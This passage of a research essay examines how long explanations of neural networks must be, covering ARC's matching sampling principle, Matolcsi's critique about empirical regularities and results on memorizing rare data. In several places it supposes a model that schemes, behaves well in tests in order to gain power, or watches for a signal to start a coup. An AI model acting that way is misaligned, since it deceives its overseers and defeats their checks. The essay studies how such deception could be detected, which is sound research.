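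The amount of redundancy also depends on the choice of variables. Chan, Lang and Jenner consider two particles that are always on the same side of some point, so their positions share information. The critics argue that this redundancy disappears if one describes the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them. Wentworth replied that physical interactions are local, which strongly favours dividing the world into local patches. The critics were not convinced, since physicists often use the centre of mass.

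This dispute matters less for naming cost than for the claim that all minds share the same concepts. A network reads its inputs in a fixed format, such as pixels or tokens, and the independent estimate applies to those variables. An explanation can switch to less correlated variables, but stating the switch takes bits.

The natural abstraction hypothesis is compatible with a list of latent variables that keeps growing as natural data is added. As Chan, Lang and Jenner describe it, each mind learns a subset of the natural abstractions, and someone has no concept of snow until they see it. New data can likewise require new variables. A collection of recipes might need variables for the cuisine and the course. Adding court judgments would add variables for the jurisdiction and the type of case, and adding chess games would add one for the opening. The list keeps growing as long as new data keeps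 covering new subjects, and levels off if the data mostly repeats old ones.

A single abstraction can also be large. Wentworth's example is the DNA sequence that the trees of a species share. It is highly redundant, since every tree carries a copy, and it helps predict trees far away, but it is far too long for a person to hold in mind. Even a small number of hidden variables could need a long description if some of them were like this.

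Condensation, a newer theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat, deals with description length more directly. It divides the description of a dataset into separate strings, each of which serves as a latent variable. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* identifies a flaw in a simple version of this scheme. Every string takes at least one bit, so many small strings can add up to much more than the best compression of the data. A tendency that holds 70% of the time, for instance, saves only about 0.12 bits per observation. The post mentions that a top-level variable could remove this rounding waste by assigning probabilities to the other variables, so that one with probability p counts for log₂(1/p) bits.

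### Networks that agree with one another

If natural data has a preferred set of hidden variables, networks trained separately should find the same ones. Huh and colleagues made a prominent version of this claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They treated images and text as two projections of one underlying reality and conjectured that larger networks with more varied training would converge on a shared representation of it. Wentworth and Lorell cite the paper as evidence that different networks largely share their internal concepts.

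Earlier evidence was mixed. Chan, Lang and Jenner cite image networks that develop similar features and learn to classify examples in a similar order, but also a 2023 experiment on small algebraic tasks in which networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data in the same order, still learned different representations.

More recent work examines what converges. A common test lists each input's nearest neighbours in two networks and counts how many the lists share. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that this local agreement has held up. It also points out that earlier comparisons between local relationships and global measures of geometry changed both the scale and the kind of thing being compared. The pattern it finds also appears in networks for video and text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes an "Aristotelian"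 alternative to the original view.

Researchers do not yet agree on what the networks are converging to. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that the networks alone are unlikely to explain why their representations are similar, because a representation also depends on the input data. Many networks also learn from similar collections of human text and photographs, so the similarity could come from what people choose to record. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem cannot settle the question, because it assumes that two models make identical predictions about the observed variables, and separately trained networks never quite do.

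Convergence is also poor evidence about how many bits it takes to describe what networks have in common. Two networks that had memorised the same million unrelated facts could represent nearly the same inputs as similar, but stating what they shared would still take a million entries. The Platonic hypothesis allows the number of bits to grow, since Huh and colleagues expect networks to need representations that capture more and more information about Z as they train on more data and tasks.

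If networks do converge, the main benefit would be that researchers who had stated the correlations in a body of text to explain one network could reuse most of that statement for the next. A billion-bit statement shared across ten networks would average 100 million bits per network, but its total length would still grow with any new structure in the data.

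## The view that the cost stays within the size of the network

ARC expects the statement of input correlations to stay manageable in length because it compares the length of an explanation with the size of the network, whose weights can capture only a limited amount of structure, however much data there is. This argument does not depend on natural data having few hidden causes.

### Explanations smaller than models

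*Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), starts from the hope that an explanation has fewer parameters than the model it explains. For example, the language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so explaining one of its behaviours, such as the correlation between the words "happy" and "smile", might take at most that many. A computer could then search for the explanation while training the model. If training consisted of trying every setting of the parameters, trying every explanation of the same length would take no longer. If training made small random changes and kept those that helped, the argument would also require that no change to the model needed a larger change to the explanation. Networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error. ARC finds this case harder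 to analyse but thinks it very plausible that the argument extends to it.

The post then gives a counterexample. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that all update together according to how many of their eight neighbours are alive. Its rules fit in perhaps 200 bits. Yet a correlation between cells might be explained only by the behaviour of one pattern of 250 cells, which can take 250 bits to write down. Other correlations could depend on still larger patterns, so the length of the rules does not limit the length of the explanations.

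ARC replies that a search can still find such patterns with little computation. A glider is a group of five live cells that travels diagonally across the grid, so it correlates events in distant places. Gliders produce a large correlation only if they appear often, which requires a large grid when the starting cells are random. A search that examines random patterns for as long as the simulation spends updating random cells should therefore find gliders about as soon as they appear in the simulation. A glider with a border of dead cells fills a block of 25 cells, and any given arrangement of 25 cells appears by chance about once in 34 million positions. A given arrangement of 250 cells appears about once in 10⁷⁵ positions, so a pattern that large would matter in practice only if many different starting arrangements led to it.

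This reply limits the time needed to find an explanation, but the explanation can still be longer than the rules. It also relies on the pattern arising from the computation, as a glider eventually does when someone runs the rules of the Game of Life. That u follows q in English is a fact about the text, so nobody can discover it by feeding random letters to a network. A language model can generate text in which u follows q, but checking whether the same is true of real text requires real text. The glider argument therefore does not show that input correlations are easy to find or short to state.

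### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC proposed a more exact conjecture, the matching sampling principle, which uses random sampling as its standard of comparison. One can estimate a network's average output by running it on 1/ε² random inputs and averaging the results. The expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. With 10,000 inputs, ε is 0.01, and if the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the typical error is about 0.005.

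According to the principle, an algorithm can do at least as well by deduction. For each architecture, meaning the layout of a network without its weights, there should be an estimator G. For every setting θ of the weights, there should also be a string π, the advice, that describes the structure of the resulting network M. The advice can be at most a constant times as long as the list of weights:

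|π| ≤ O(|θ|)

Given the weights and the advice, the estimator has to work for every tolerance ε. It can use about as much time as sampling would:

running time ≤ O(Time(M) / ε²)

The estimator's squared error must be no larger than the expected squared error of sampling, and the estimator must be mechanistic. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the working rule is that the estimator never assumes that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. Suppose the advice suggests only that the average output is 0, and the estimator then runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an average of 1, but a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because nothing it has learned about the network's structure connects those 100 inputs to the others. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation, but the estimator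 cannot give the right answer until it receives that explanation.

There is an easy way to cheat. The average output takes only a few dozen bits to write down, so the advice could simply contain it. The Alignment Research Center prevents this by giving the network a second input c, called the context. The estimator now has to estimate the average over x for a context chosen at random. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ different averages, far too many to list in the advice for a network with a trillion weights. The error condition becomes

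E_c[ (G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])² ] ≤ ε² · E_c[ Var_x M(c, x) ]

where E_c and E_x are averages over random contexts and random inputs, and Var_x is the variance over inputs. ARC asks for accuracy on average over contexts because a context could itself encode a program, and advice written before anyone knew the context could not explain the hardest programs.

The principle divides the work between advice and running time. Suppose a circuit reads 100 random bits, and a simple estimate that ignores correlations puts its average output at 0.5. The true average is 0.49, a difference that sampling can detect with about 10,000 runs. If the difference arises because several gates reuse the same inputs, the advice should include that fact. But perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The advice should then include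 the fact that only ten bits matter but leave out the 49%, which has no further explanation. The estimator can calculate that figure by checking all 1,024 combinations. If it has time for only 512, it can assume that the rest are evenly split. Its expected squared error is then about a quarter of that from sampling with 512 runs, a moderate improvement. ARC therefore aims only to match sampling in the worst case and hopes to do much better on trained networks, which have more structure.

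The principle fixes the advice before the tolerance, so one string has to serve for every level of accuracy. A more accurate estimate can take more time but cannot use more advice. An explanation would therefore have to stop naming correlations at some point and leave the rest to computation, whereas under the break-even rule the list of correlations worth naming can keep growing with the number of inputs. ARC's partial solution for one kind of two-layer network does not yet meet this standard, since ARC claims only that the advice fits when 1/ε² is smaller than the width of the hidden layer.

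### Why an explanation as large as the network is acceptable

ARC's explanations can be as long and as incomprehensible as the network, because only an algorithm has to read them. For a structured network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for a single explanation of roughly a trillion parameters that an algorithm can use to answer random questions about the network.

The limit on the explanation's length comes partly from the need to find it. In a version of the principle that ARC calls "train and explain", a second algorithm follows the training run and builds the advice as the network learns. Its running time can be at most a constant multiple of the training time. If it took exactly as long as training, the total computation would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. Under the plan in ARC's June 2026 overview, each new fact the network learns would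 also go into the advice. ARC wants to follow the training because the finished weights may hide their structure. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing practical beyond what the program does, and a network's weights could in principle be scrambled in the same way.

Each training step would update the explanation along with the weights. An explanation roughly as large as the network would add about as much work as the step already takes, whereas one a thousand times larger would make the step about a thousand times slower. The estimator's time limit also restricts the explanation's size. At ε = 1, the estimator has time for only about one run of the network, so it cannot read advice much longer than the number of operations in that run.

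ARC also gives a more philosophical argument for the limit, that it would be an "outrageous coincidence" for an object to contain much more non-redundant structure than its own size. Redundant structure presumably includes gliders, whose behaviour follows from the rules. The argument is more convincing for a network's weights than for its inputs. A trillion weights can always be described by listing a trillion numbers, but the text that a network reads can be much larger than the network.

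On this view, an explanation may be as large as the network, but its size must not keep growing with the dataset. Suppose a network has a billion weights, and its explanation has to state one number for every thousand tokens of text. With a trillion tokens, the explanation contains a billion numbers and is about as large as the network. With 100 trillion tokens, it is a hundred times larger, and as the text grows further it will exceed any fixed multiple of the network's size. To test this view, researchers would have to hold the network's size fixed while increasing the data, because if developers always enlarged the two together, an explanation proportional to the dataset could stay within the limit indefinitely.

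The limit is much looser than surprise accounting's standard for a good explanation. At 16 bits per number, an explanation with a trillion numbers takes 16 trillion bits to state. If it saved one bit of surprise per token, it would take 16 trillion tokens to offset that length. Under the matching sampling principle, the advice only has to stay within the length limit and make the estimates accurate enough, even if it never saves as many bits as it takes to state.

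### Inputs that are not random

The principle assumes uniformly random input bits, so there are no input correlations to state. To cover structured inputs, the Alignment Research Center suggests building a generative model into the network. For example, someone studying a classifier of animal pictures could treat M as a generator that turns random noise into a picture of an animal, followed by the classifier. The inputs to the combined network are then independent, and the correlations among pixels result from the generator's weights.

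This moves the cost of stating input correlations into θ. If the classifier has 100 million weights and the generator has a billion, the advice can be as long as a constant times 1.1 billion, about eleven times the limit for the classifier alone. The principle does not determine how large a generator must be to reproduce natural inputs accurately enough. A generator that needed a separate weight for every rare fact in the data would satisfy the principle and still grow with the dataset.

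Without the generator, a network's size does not always limit its naming cost, which can depend entirely on the data. A network that passes 1,000 input bits straight to its output takes very few bits to describe. But if its inputs are the 500 randomly matched pairs from the earlier example, an explanation of how its outputs vary together has to include all of the matches, which take about 4,260 bits to specify.

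A network trained to predict text is a more favourable case, because it does better than chance only by using regularities, and its weights must contain most of the regularities it uses. The naming cost stays within the size of the network only if the network's performance depends little on correlations it has not learned. Networks that pick up patterns while reading a long document may be an exception, since those patterns can be absent from the weights. An explanation could state the general method such a network uses to find patterns, but predicting how well the method works would still require some description of the patterns in the documents.

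### Structure and randomness in a string of bits

ARC's June 2026 overview draws on the theory of short programs for a general account of structure. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal computer. It is very low for a million zeros, but almost always about a million bits for a million fair coin flips, because hardly any such string has a program much shorter than itself. Yet the flips have no structure worth describing beyond their randomness.

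Sophistication measures only the structure. Informally, it is the length of the shortest program that specifies a set S of which x is a typical member. S must be small enough to capture the regularities in x, and the bits that pick x out of S must look random. Suppose x records a million flips of a biased coin, exactly 900,000 of them heads. Let S be the set of all such sequences. Specifying S takes about 20 bits for the number of heads, plus a short fixed program. Picking x out of S takes about 469,000 bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of x is therefore about 469,000 bits, but almost none of this is sophistication.

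Surprise accounting makes a similar division, in which the naming cost roughly corresponds to the bits that specify S, and the remaining surprise to the bits that pick out x. This comparison is an inference, since ARC uses sophistication mainly to think about weights. A trained network's weights would be extremely unlikely as a random draw, but they may be typical of some narrower distribution. If the advice specified that distribution, a method that works for random networks might also work for the trained one.

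Neither quantity takes running time into account, and no algorithm can compute either of them for every string. ARC therefore also considers versions that allow only programs that finish within a time limit. The time limit matters for AlphaZero, a network that learned board games without a training set. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed could reproduce its weights, but only by repeating the training. ARC suggests that the advice could be a series of programs starting with this one, each longer and faster than the last. Gliders involve the same trade-off between length and time. The rules of the Game of Life already determine how gliders behave, but writing the glider down saves the time needed to find it.

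AlphaZero is an unusually easy case because the rules of its games take the place of training data. To reproduce a language model by training it, a program would also need the training text or some way to generate it. A program could instead list the weights. The Kolmogorov complexity of a language model is therefore at most about the size of its weights or the combined size of its training code and compressed training data, whichever is smaller.

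The Alignment Research Center (ARC) outlines an approach that would make explanations smaller than the models they explain. It first requires an estimator that works without advice on every network that nobody can compress efficiently. For any other network, the advice would be a compressed version that can quickly rebuild the original, and the estimator would analyse that version. The hope is that any structure capable of misleading the estimator also makes the network compressible. ARC does not know whether an algorithm could learn the compressed version during training. The approach would also demand a lot of the estimator. In the Game of Life, for example, the rules are already so short that the estimator would have to discover gliders without advice.

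For data, no theorem can guarantee a short description of structure, because some strings do not have one. A counting argument proves this result in algorithmic statistics, the study of how well simple sets can describe data. Fewer than 2^(400,001) programs of up to 400,000 bits print a set of million-bit strings and then stop. Of the sets they print, those with at most 2^(599,998) members together contain fewer than 2^(999,999) strings, which is less than half of all million-bit strings. Let x be the first million-bit string, in numerical order, that belongs to none of these smaller sets.

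About 400,000 bits are enough to reconstruct x. Anyone who knew how many programs of up to 400,000 bits eventually stop could run them all until that many had stopped, collect the sets they describe and find x. Writing down that number takes about 400,000 bits. But any set that contains x and can be described in at most 400,000 bits has more than 2^(599,998) members. Picking x out of it as a random member would take about 600,000 bits, which is 200,000 more than x needs in total. No such set captures the structure of x, so stating that structure takes more than 400,000 bits, which is two-fifths of the string's length.

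Natural text is unlikely to resemble x, which would take an extremely long computation to find. But the example shows that no guarantee can cover all possible data. A guarantee for natural data would need an assumption about how that data is produced, such as the natural abstraction hypothesis.

### ARC's own doubts

*Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* identifies finding explanations as the place where ARC's plan is most likely to fail. It reports no strong argument that finding them is always feasible, and no compelling counterexample. The June 2026 overview, which gives its author's views and not those of the whole organisation, describes the work on identifying structure as containing "a lot of half-baked thoughts". ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and the author wrote that continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning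 sign. ARC had also spent very little time thinking concretely about real-world data, for which the author expected estimates to need at least some prior assumption about the input distribution.

In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, ARC's founder and executive director, considers it "very likely" that good explanations exist in principle for everything that neural networks do. He sees a less than 50-50 chance that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour itself. His main evidence is the history of mathematics, in which people working by hand have discovered thousands of surprising patterns and reliably explained them. Gradient descent now discovers much more complicated behaviours, and he hopes it can find their explanations too.

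That history is weaker evidence about the cost of stating correlations, because mathematical patterns follow from definitions, while many facts in natural text do not follow from anything the network computes. Even without natural data, ARC cannot yet explain the simplest trained networks. Its AlgZoo models are very small networks trained on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list, and in the discussion of the post, ARC says that explaining them would be a huge milestone. It is also prepared to give up on any method that does not scale as well as training.

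Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months. The 10% covers efficiently finding explanations for trained networks, extending the methods to real-world data and making sufficiently accurate estimates. He gives no separate figure for extending them to real-world data.

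## The view that natural data has too many separate facts

David Matolcsi was a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, and left because he had become very sceptical of its plans. He then wrote three posts, which ARC recommends, about the obstacles it faces. He worries most about empirical regularities, the facts about the data that nothing in the network's computation can explain. He recalls that the team often put off its hardest questions until someone had dealt with these regularities.

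### Facts from outside the network

The language model GPT-2 continues the word "Barack" with "Obama". A full explanation would include the 2008 election, the economic and political conditions behind its result, and the decisions of the previous administration. Matolcsi follows this chain of causes back to the Big Bang. An explanation of GPT-2 cannot contain all that history. It can only state that "Obama" usually came after "Barack" in the training text.

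Each such fact takes few bits to state. Specifying a pair of tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 31 bits. If "Obama" makes up one token in 100,000, knowing the pair saves up to 16.6 bits each time it appears, so stating it saves bits overall from the second appearance. Stating pairs with much rarer names would also save bits after a few appearances. In a large enough body of text, the shortest description could therefore include nearly every fact that recurs, unless some follow from others.

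Matolcsi is concerned with how a search for explanations would decide what belongs on the list, and he does not estimate how many bits the list would take. One can infer from his argument that the list might approach the size of the dataset, but only if most facts in natural data are both rare and unrelated.

### Stating facts and deriving them

Suppose a network has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth. It uses both facts but has learned nothing that connects them. By most standards, an explanation of the network would be better if it derived both from gravity. But a search that rewards such connections could end up rediscovering Newton's theory, which the network never learned. This could take far more computation than training did, and the search could run out of computation before it reached anything relevant to deception.

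Surprise accounting makes this problem worse, because a law that replaces a thousand separate facts lowers the total surprise. The shortest explanation of the correlations might depend on a theory nobody has discovered. An explanation limited to what the network has learned would be easier to find, but longer.

The opposite mistake is to accept too much as given. If a model behaves well in every test, an explanation could record this as one more empirical regularity, and so miss that the model aims to gain power and behaves well in tests because that helps it do so. Matolcsi wants the search to break the good behaviour down into those two claims when they are the real cause, while still accepting "Obama" as given.

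Matolcsi uses the term "capacity allocation" for the choice of where to spend effort. When he left ARC, its plan was to write a loss function, a formula that scores an explanation by how much it explains and how important that is. A search with a fixed budget would then find the easiest and most important parts first. He knew of no good proposal for such a formula.

Excluding everything the network believes about the world would not solve the problem. Those beliefs may be impossible to separate from the network's reasoning, and some of them matter for safety, such as its estimate of how likely it is to receive a signal to start a coup. The network's reasoning may also have regularities that the network cannot explain, just as human psychology has regularities that people cannot explain.

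Tools add facts that are not in the weights. If a network solves problems by running Python code, its success depends on the Python interpreter working. If it searches the web or talks to people, its success depends on them too. ARC's answer was that the explanation only needs to include as much information about these things as the network contains. Matolcsi never understood how this fitted with the aim of explaining the network's actual success, since the network's information about its tools could be wrong.

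One defence of ARC's plan is that training already allocates capacity. A language model cannot store a separate fact for every kind of falling fruit, yet gradient descent somehow gets it to compress those facts and memorise the name "Obama". A search for explanations that ran alongside training might treat the facts that the model memorises as basic. The objection is that training only has to find what improves predictions. The explanation must also cover scheming, which may not affect the network's performance, without using capacity on everything else that doesn't affect performance.

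### ARC's reply

ARC's agenda had changed by the time it replied in 2026. It had previously expected to treat some logical facts as empirical regularities, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. This was alarming because "the model tells the truth" could be treated the same way. ARC now intends to explain everything in a purely computational system. For example, an estimator should be able to deduce that a chess-playing network is 96.2% less likely to beat a given opponent after losing its queen, and this estimate should be more accurate than one made by playing out a set of games. Empirical regularities arise only when the inputs come from an unknown distribution.

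ARC no longer thinks it needs capacity allocation for the computational part, because the estimator can work out unimportant details by running for longer. If a question is so specific that it takes n bits to pick out, the estimator may need another n bits of advice to answer it.

ARC accepts that someone still has to decide which facts about the data to include, and would like them to be roughly the facts the network has learned. It proposes learning them the same way the network does, by training flexible machine-learning representations to predict intermediate quantities. Because the network learns by reducing its loss, the measure of its error, ARC expects that learning everything about the environment needed to predict the loss would capture at least everything the network could have learned.

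To avoid accepting good behaviour as a basic fact, ARC prefers the simplest facts that are enough to derive the network's performance. "Obama follows Barack" is simple and is represented by a tiny set of the network's parameters, whereas "The model always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the model. A hypothesis that nature draws inputs at random and discards any on which the model would misbehave has to include the model in its description of nature. ARC argues that no Bayesian or machine-learning system would adopt such a complicated hypothesis.

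The result would be what ARC calls "a giant conjunction of facts", corresponding very roughly to a subset of the model's parameters. Sometimes no shorter explanation exists. For example, if f is a randomly chosen function, no explanation of pairs of x and f(x) is shorter than f itself. But ARC believes that a model capable of dangerous misalignment must also contain machinery for planning, memory and inference. The behavior of that machinery follows from the computation, so the explanation can derive it from a smaller set of facts about the data.

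This reply addresses the concern about deception better than the concern about how much an explanation must state. It gives a reason to expect that the list of facts could be smaller than the network, but even on this view the list will be enormous, and a larger network trained on more text could need a longer one. The comparison with a subset of the parameters is also an expectation that ARC has not tested, and does not plan to test until it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

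The proposal to learn whatever predicts the loss could also require learning facts the network does not know. If a network has never learned a name, its loss is higher wherever that name appears. An explanation of its average loss could include how common unfamiliar names are without listing them, but predicting the loss on a particular document would require knowing which names are in it.

In its June 2026 overview, ARC explains why it would learn facts about the data from samples but not judge the network that way. Nobody can deduce how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice, so these frequencies have to be estimated from samples. Training has heavily optimised the network's parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, whereas the facts of nature haven't been optimised this way unless someone has tampered with the data.

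A simple case shows the possible gain from this division. Suppose each input is one number from a bell curve with a known standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, and a network fails whenever the number exceeds 4. If the true mean is 0, it fails about once in 32,000 inputs. One can estimate that rate by counting failures in a sample, or by using the same sample to estimate the mean and then calculating how much of the bell curve lies above 4. With a large sample, the calculation's expected squared error is about 1,800 times smaller than that of counting. But the calculation relies on the inputs following a bell curve. If most values above 4 come from unusual cases unrelated to the rest of the data, the calculation will miss them, and an explanation would have to state them separately.

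### Replacing the data with a generator

ARC suggested adding a generative model to the network, which seems to avoid empirical regularities altogether. If a third network, the catastrophe detector, classifies the network's actions as catastrophic or not, then how often catastrophes occur is a purely mathematical question about three known networks. A reader of Matolcsi's post suggested that this might be enough.

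Matolcsi agreed that this was part of the appeal of catastrophe detectors, but doubted that it would help much. The generator has to be trained on real data, so its weights contain the facts the explanation was supposed to avoid. A search would again have to either accept "Obama" as given or look for a reason. Some behaviour also can't be handled this way, because nobody can write down a formal model of everything a network might find on the internet or hear from a person.

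The reader replied that the extra computation, at least, should be manageable. If explaining a network while it trains adds only a small fraction to the computation used in training, the same should be true of the generator, which developers would have to train anyway. But he accepted that this requires a way to explain a network trained to predict real inputs, and Matolcsi answered that the generator "just passes the buck".

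An ARC researcher who had hoped to set the issue aside also came to agree with Matolcsi. He concluded that any realistic application to alignment has to deal with empirical regularities, because any model that poses a real alignment problem will have learned from real data. He did not think dealing with them was harder than the rest of the project, and he expected the problem to become more concrete once ARC had a working notion of explanation.

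### Why a learner memorises rare examples

Learning theory formalizes the claim that natural data contains many separate facts. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) tries to explain why image classifiers fit nearly all their training labels, including wrong ones. It treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for example, include many species, seen in close-up, among leaves or in the sky. A few subpopulations are common, but a long tail of rare ones makes up a substantial share of the data.

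In the basic model there are N kinds of example, each with its own label. A learner sees n labeled examples and then has to label a new one. Each kind's frequency is drawn at random from a list of possible frequencies, independently of the others, and the frequencies are then rescaled to add up to 1. The learner does not know which kinds are common. The labels are independent of the frequencies, and for many kinds the learner cannot guess the label from those of other kinds.

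Examples whose kind appears exactly once in the training data are called singletons. Feldman proves that every learning algorithm satisfies

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ · (expected number of singletons the trained model gets wrong)

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind. The quantity τ₁ is the average frequency of a kind that has appeared once in n examples. Because labels and frequencies are independent, a kind that the model gets wrong is just as likely to be common as any other singleton. Each mistake therefore adds τ₁ to the expected error. The best learner makes none of these mistakes. It gives every kind it has seen the correct label and makes its best guess about the rest.

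Feldman's two-frequency example shows why this leads to memorising useless facts. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, and half the data comes from uncommon kinds of example and half from very rare ones. Each kind is equally likely to have either of two labels.

| | Uncommon kinds | Very rare kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 500 | 500,000 |
| Frequency of each | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
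| Expected singletons | 184 | 500 |
| Error removed by memorising their labels | 9.2 percentage points | 0.025 percentage points |

Almost all the benefit comes from 184 labels, but the learner cannot identify them. A singleton has a 27% chance of belonging to an uncommon kind, so the best strategy is to memorise the labels of all the singletons, about 680 in total.

A more natural case has 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, with the frequency of the i-th most common kind proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are singletons, the only examples of their kind. With two labels, the lowest possible error is 8.5%, and a learner that guesses on the singletons has an error about 4 percentage points higher. Memorising singletons helps only if enough kinds have a frequency near 1/n, where n is the number of examples. If every kind is much more common or much rarer than that, there may still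 be many singletons, but memorising them hardly helps.

Feldman reports that he and Chiyuan Zhang later tested the theory on standard image collections. They found that networks had memorised some training examples, many of them unusual but correctly labelled, and that removing these examples significantly reduced accuracy. In some cases, removing one training picture affected the network's answer on a similar unusual picture in the test set. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) examined the same question for language tasks. These experiments support the idea that rare examples are useful, but they do not measure how many separate facts natural data contains.

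### When whole examples have to be stored

A label can be as short as one bit. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, prove that for some tasks, an accurate learner must store most of the content of its rare examples too. Their main theorem is

I(X; M | P) = Ω(nd)

Here X is a dataset of n examples with about d bits each, M is the trained model and P is the true distribution of the data. The left side measures how much someone who already knows P could learn about X from M. Ω(nd) means at least a constant fraction of the dataset's nd bits. So the model contains a lot of information specific to its training sample.

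The theorem applies to any learner whose error is close to the lowest possible for its sample size. The learner is given a description of how problems of this type are generated, but not the particular distribution it faces. The theorem requires a constant fraction of the examples to be singletons, and its proof assumes that subpopulations are independent of one another. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that independence is a significant simplification for language and images, though they believe weaker results would hold without it.

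The proof turns learning into a game between two players. Alice receives one example from each of k subpopulations and sends Bob a single message. Bob receives a new example from one of these subpopulations, chosen at random, and has to predict its label. If a learning algorithm is accurate, Alice can do well by training a model on her examples and sending it to Bob. Any lower limit on the information in her message therefore applies to the model too.

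One of their tasks imitates text prediction. Each subpopulation has a reference string of d random bits. An example identifies the subpopulation and gives the start of its string, cut off at a random point, and the label is the next bit. Alice does not know where Bob's string will stop, so any bit she has seen could be the one he needs, and she cannot safely leave any out. If the strings contain no errors and the learner's error is within ε of the lowest possible, it must store on average at least

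((d + 1) / 2) · (1 − h(2ε)) bits

per singleton, where h(p) is the entropy in bits of a coin with probability p of heads. For strings of 1,000 bits and an ε of 1%, this is about 430 of the roughly 500 bits in an average example.

Under these assumptions, the third answer to the scaling question looks right. The model approaches the size of the dataset because it has to store much of it. But the theorem concerns what a learner must store when there is too little data to determine what matters.

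### From stored bits to stated bits

Another task from Brown and colleagues shows that a description of the data can be much smaller than what a learner has to store. Suppose there are 1,000 clusters of examples, each example has 10,000 yes-or-no features, and the learner has to tell which cluster an example belongs to. Each cluster has fixed values for about 350 features, and the rest are random. After one example from a cluster, the learner cannot tell the 350 fixed features from the 9,650 random ones. It can still do well by storing whole examples, because a new example agrees with a stored one from its own cluster on about 5,175 features and with one from any other cluster on about 5,000. An accurate learner has to store a constant fraction of all 10,000 features for each cluster.

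Someone who knows the distribution needs far fewer bits. Listing 20 of a cluster's fixed features and their values takes about 286 bits. An example from another cluster matches all 20 only about one time in a million, so with 1,000 clusters, about one example in 1,000 would match another cluster's list. All 1,000 lists take about 286,000 bits, while a dataset with one example per cluster takes 10 million.

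More data also reduces what the learner has to store. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) shows that each further example from a cluster in this task divides the irrelevant information by about four, because it helps the learner rule out random features. In a similar task with bell-shaped clusters, the irrelevant information falls only in inverse proportion to the number of examples. In a mixture of clusters, those with the fewest examples contribute most of the irrelevant information.

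If the number of clusters is fixed, singletons disappear as the dataset grows. With 1,000 equally common clusters, a dataset of 1,000 examples has about 368 singletons, and a dataset of 10,000 should have at most one. Brown and colleagues therefore have to adapt the distribution to the sample size to get their strongest result. In natural data, the number of rare clusters may grow with the dataset, but that is an empirical claim that the theorem cannot establish.

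An explanation also has an advantage over the learner because its author can know the frequencies. In the two-frequency example, stating one kind's label takes about 20 bits, 19 to pick out the kind and one for the label. Stating the label removes at most one bit of surprise each time that kind appears, so the kind must appear about 20 times to offset those 20 bits. That takes about 20,000 inputs for an uncommon kind and about 20 million for a very rare one. With a million inputs, the best explanation would state none of the very rare labels, though the learner had to memorise about 500 of them after 1,000 examples.

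The explanation may not even need the common facts. Feldman's theory predicts a learner's average error from the frequencies and the sample size, without using any particular label. An explanation of a network's average accuracy could likewise state that each kind of example keeps the same label and that the network has stored the labels it saw. In the clusters task, it could state that new examples share about 350 features with the stored example from their cluster, without listing those features. The stored examples are already in the weights, which ARC's estimator receives separately. These short explanations are inferred from the theorems, and they would not be enough to predict what the network does with one particular rare case, because that prediction might need the facts they leave out.

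The theorems also cannot show that the list of facts stays short. In the clusters task, even the economical description takes 286 bits per cluster, so a million clusters would take about 286 million bits. This growth comes from the assumption that clusters are unrelated, and whether that holds for natural data is in dispute. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of this research, says it is unclear how far the results extend to more typical datasets.

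Rare facts can also combine. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a network that has memorised rare examples can use them to handle new combinations of their features. If 100 rare shapes could each appear in any of 100 rare colours, there would be 10,000 kinds of object, most of them absent from the training data. An explanation could cover them all with 200 facts and a rule for combining them. If each combination instead had its own label, unrelated to its shape or colour, the explanation would need 10,000 facts.

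## How the structure in natural data grows with the amount of data

The amount of structure in natural data should level off as the data grows if the data has only a few hidden causes, but should grow nearly as fast as the data if it consists mostly of separate facts. Researchers have been estimating this growth in text since at least 1990. Most use excess entropy, the information, in bits, that one half of a long sequence carries about the other half.

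### Three growth classes

Let S(n) be the entropy of n consecutive symbols, the average number of bits it takes to describe them. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, split it into two parts:

S(n) = s · n + S₁(n)

Here s is the surprise per symbol that remains after someone has read an unlimited amount of the sequence, and S₁(n) is the rest of S(n). Two neighbouring blocks of n symbols share 2S(n) − S(2n) bits of information, which equals 2S₁(n) − S₁(2n) because the terms in s cancel. Fair coin flips therefore have no excess entropy, although each flip takes one bit to describe.

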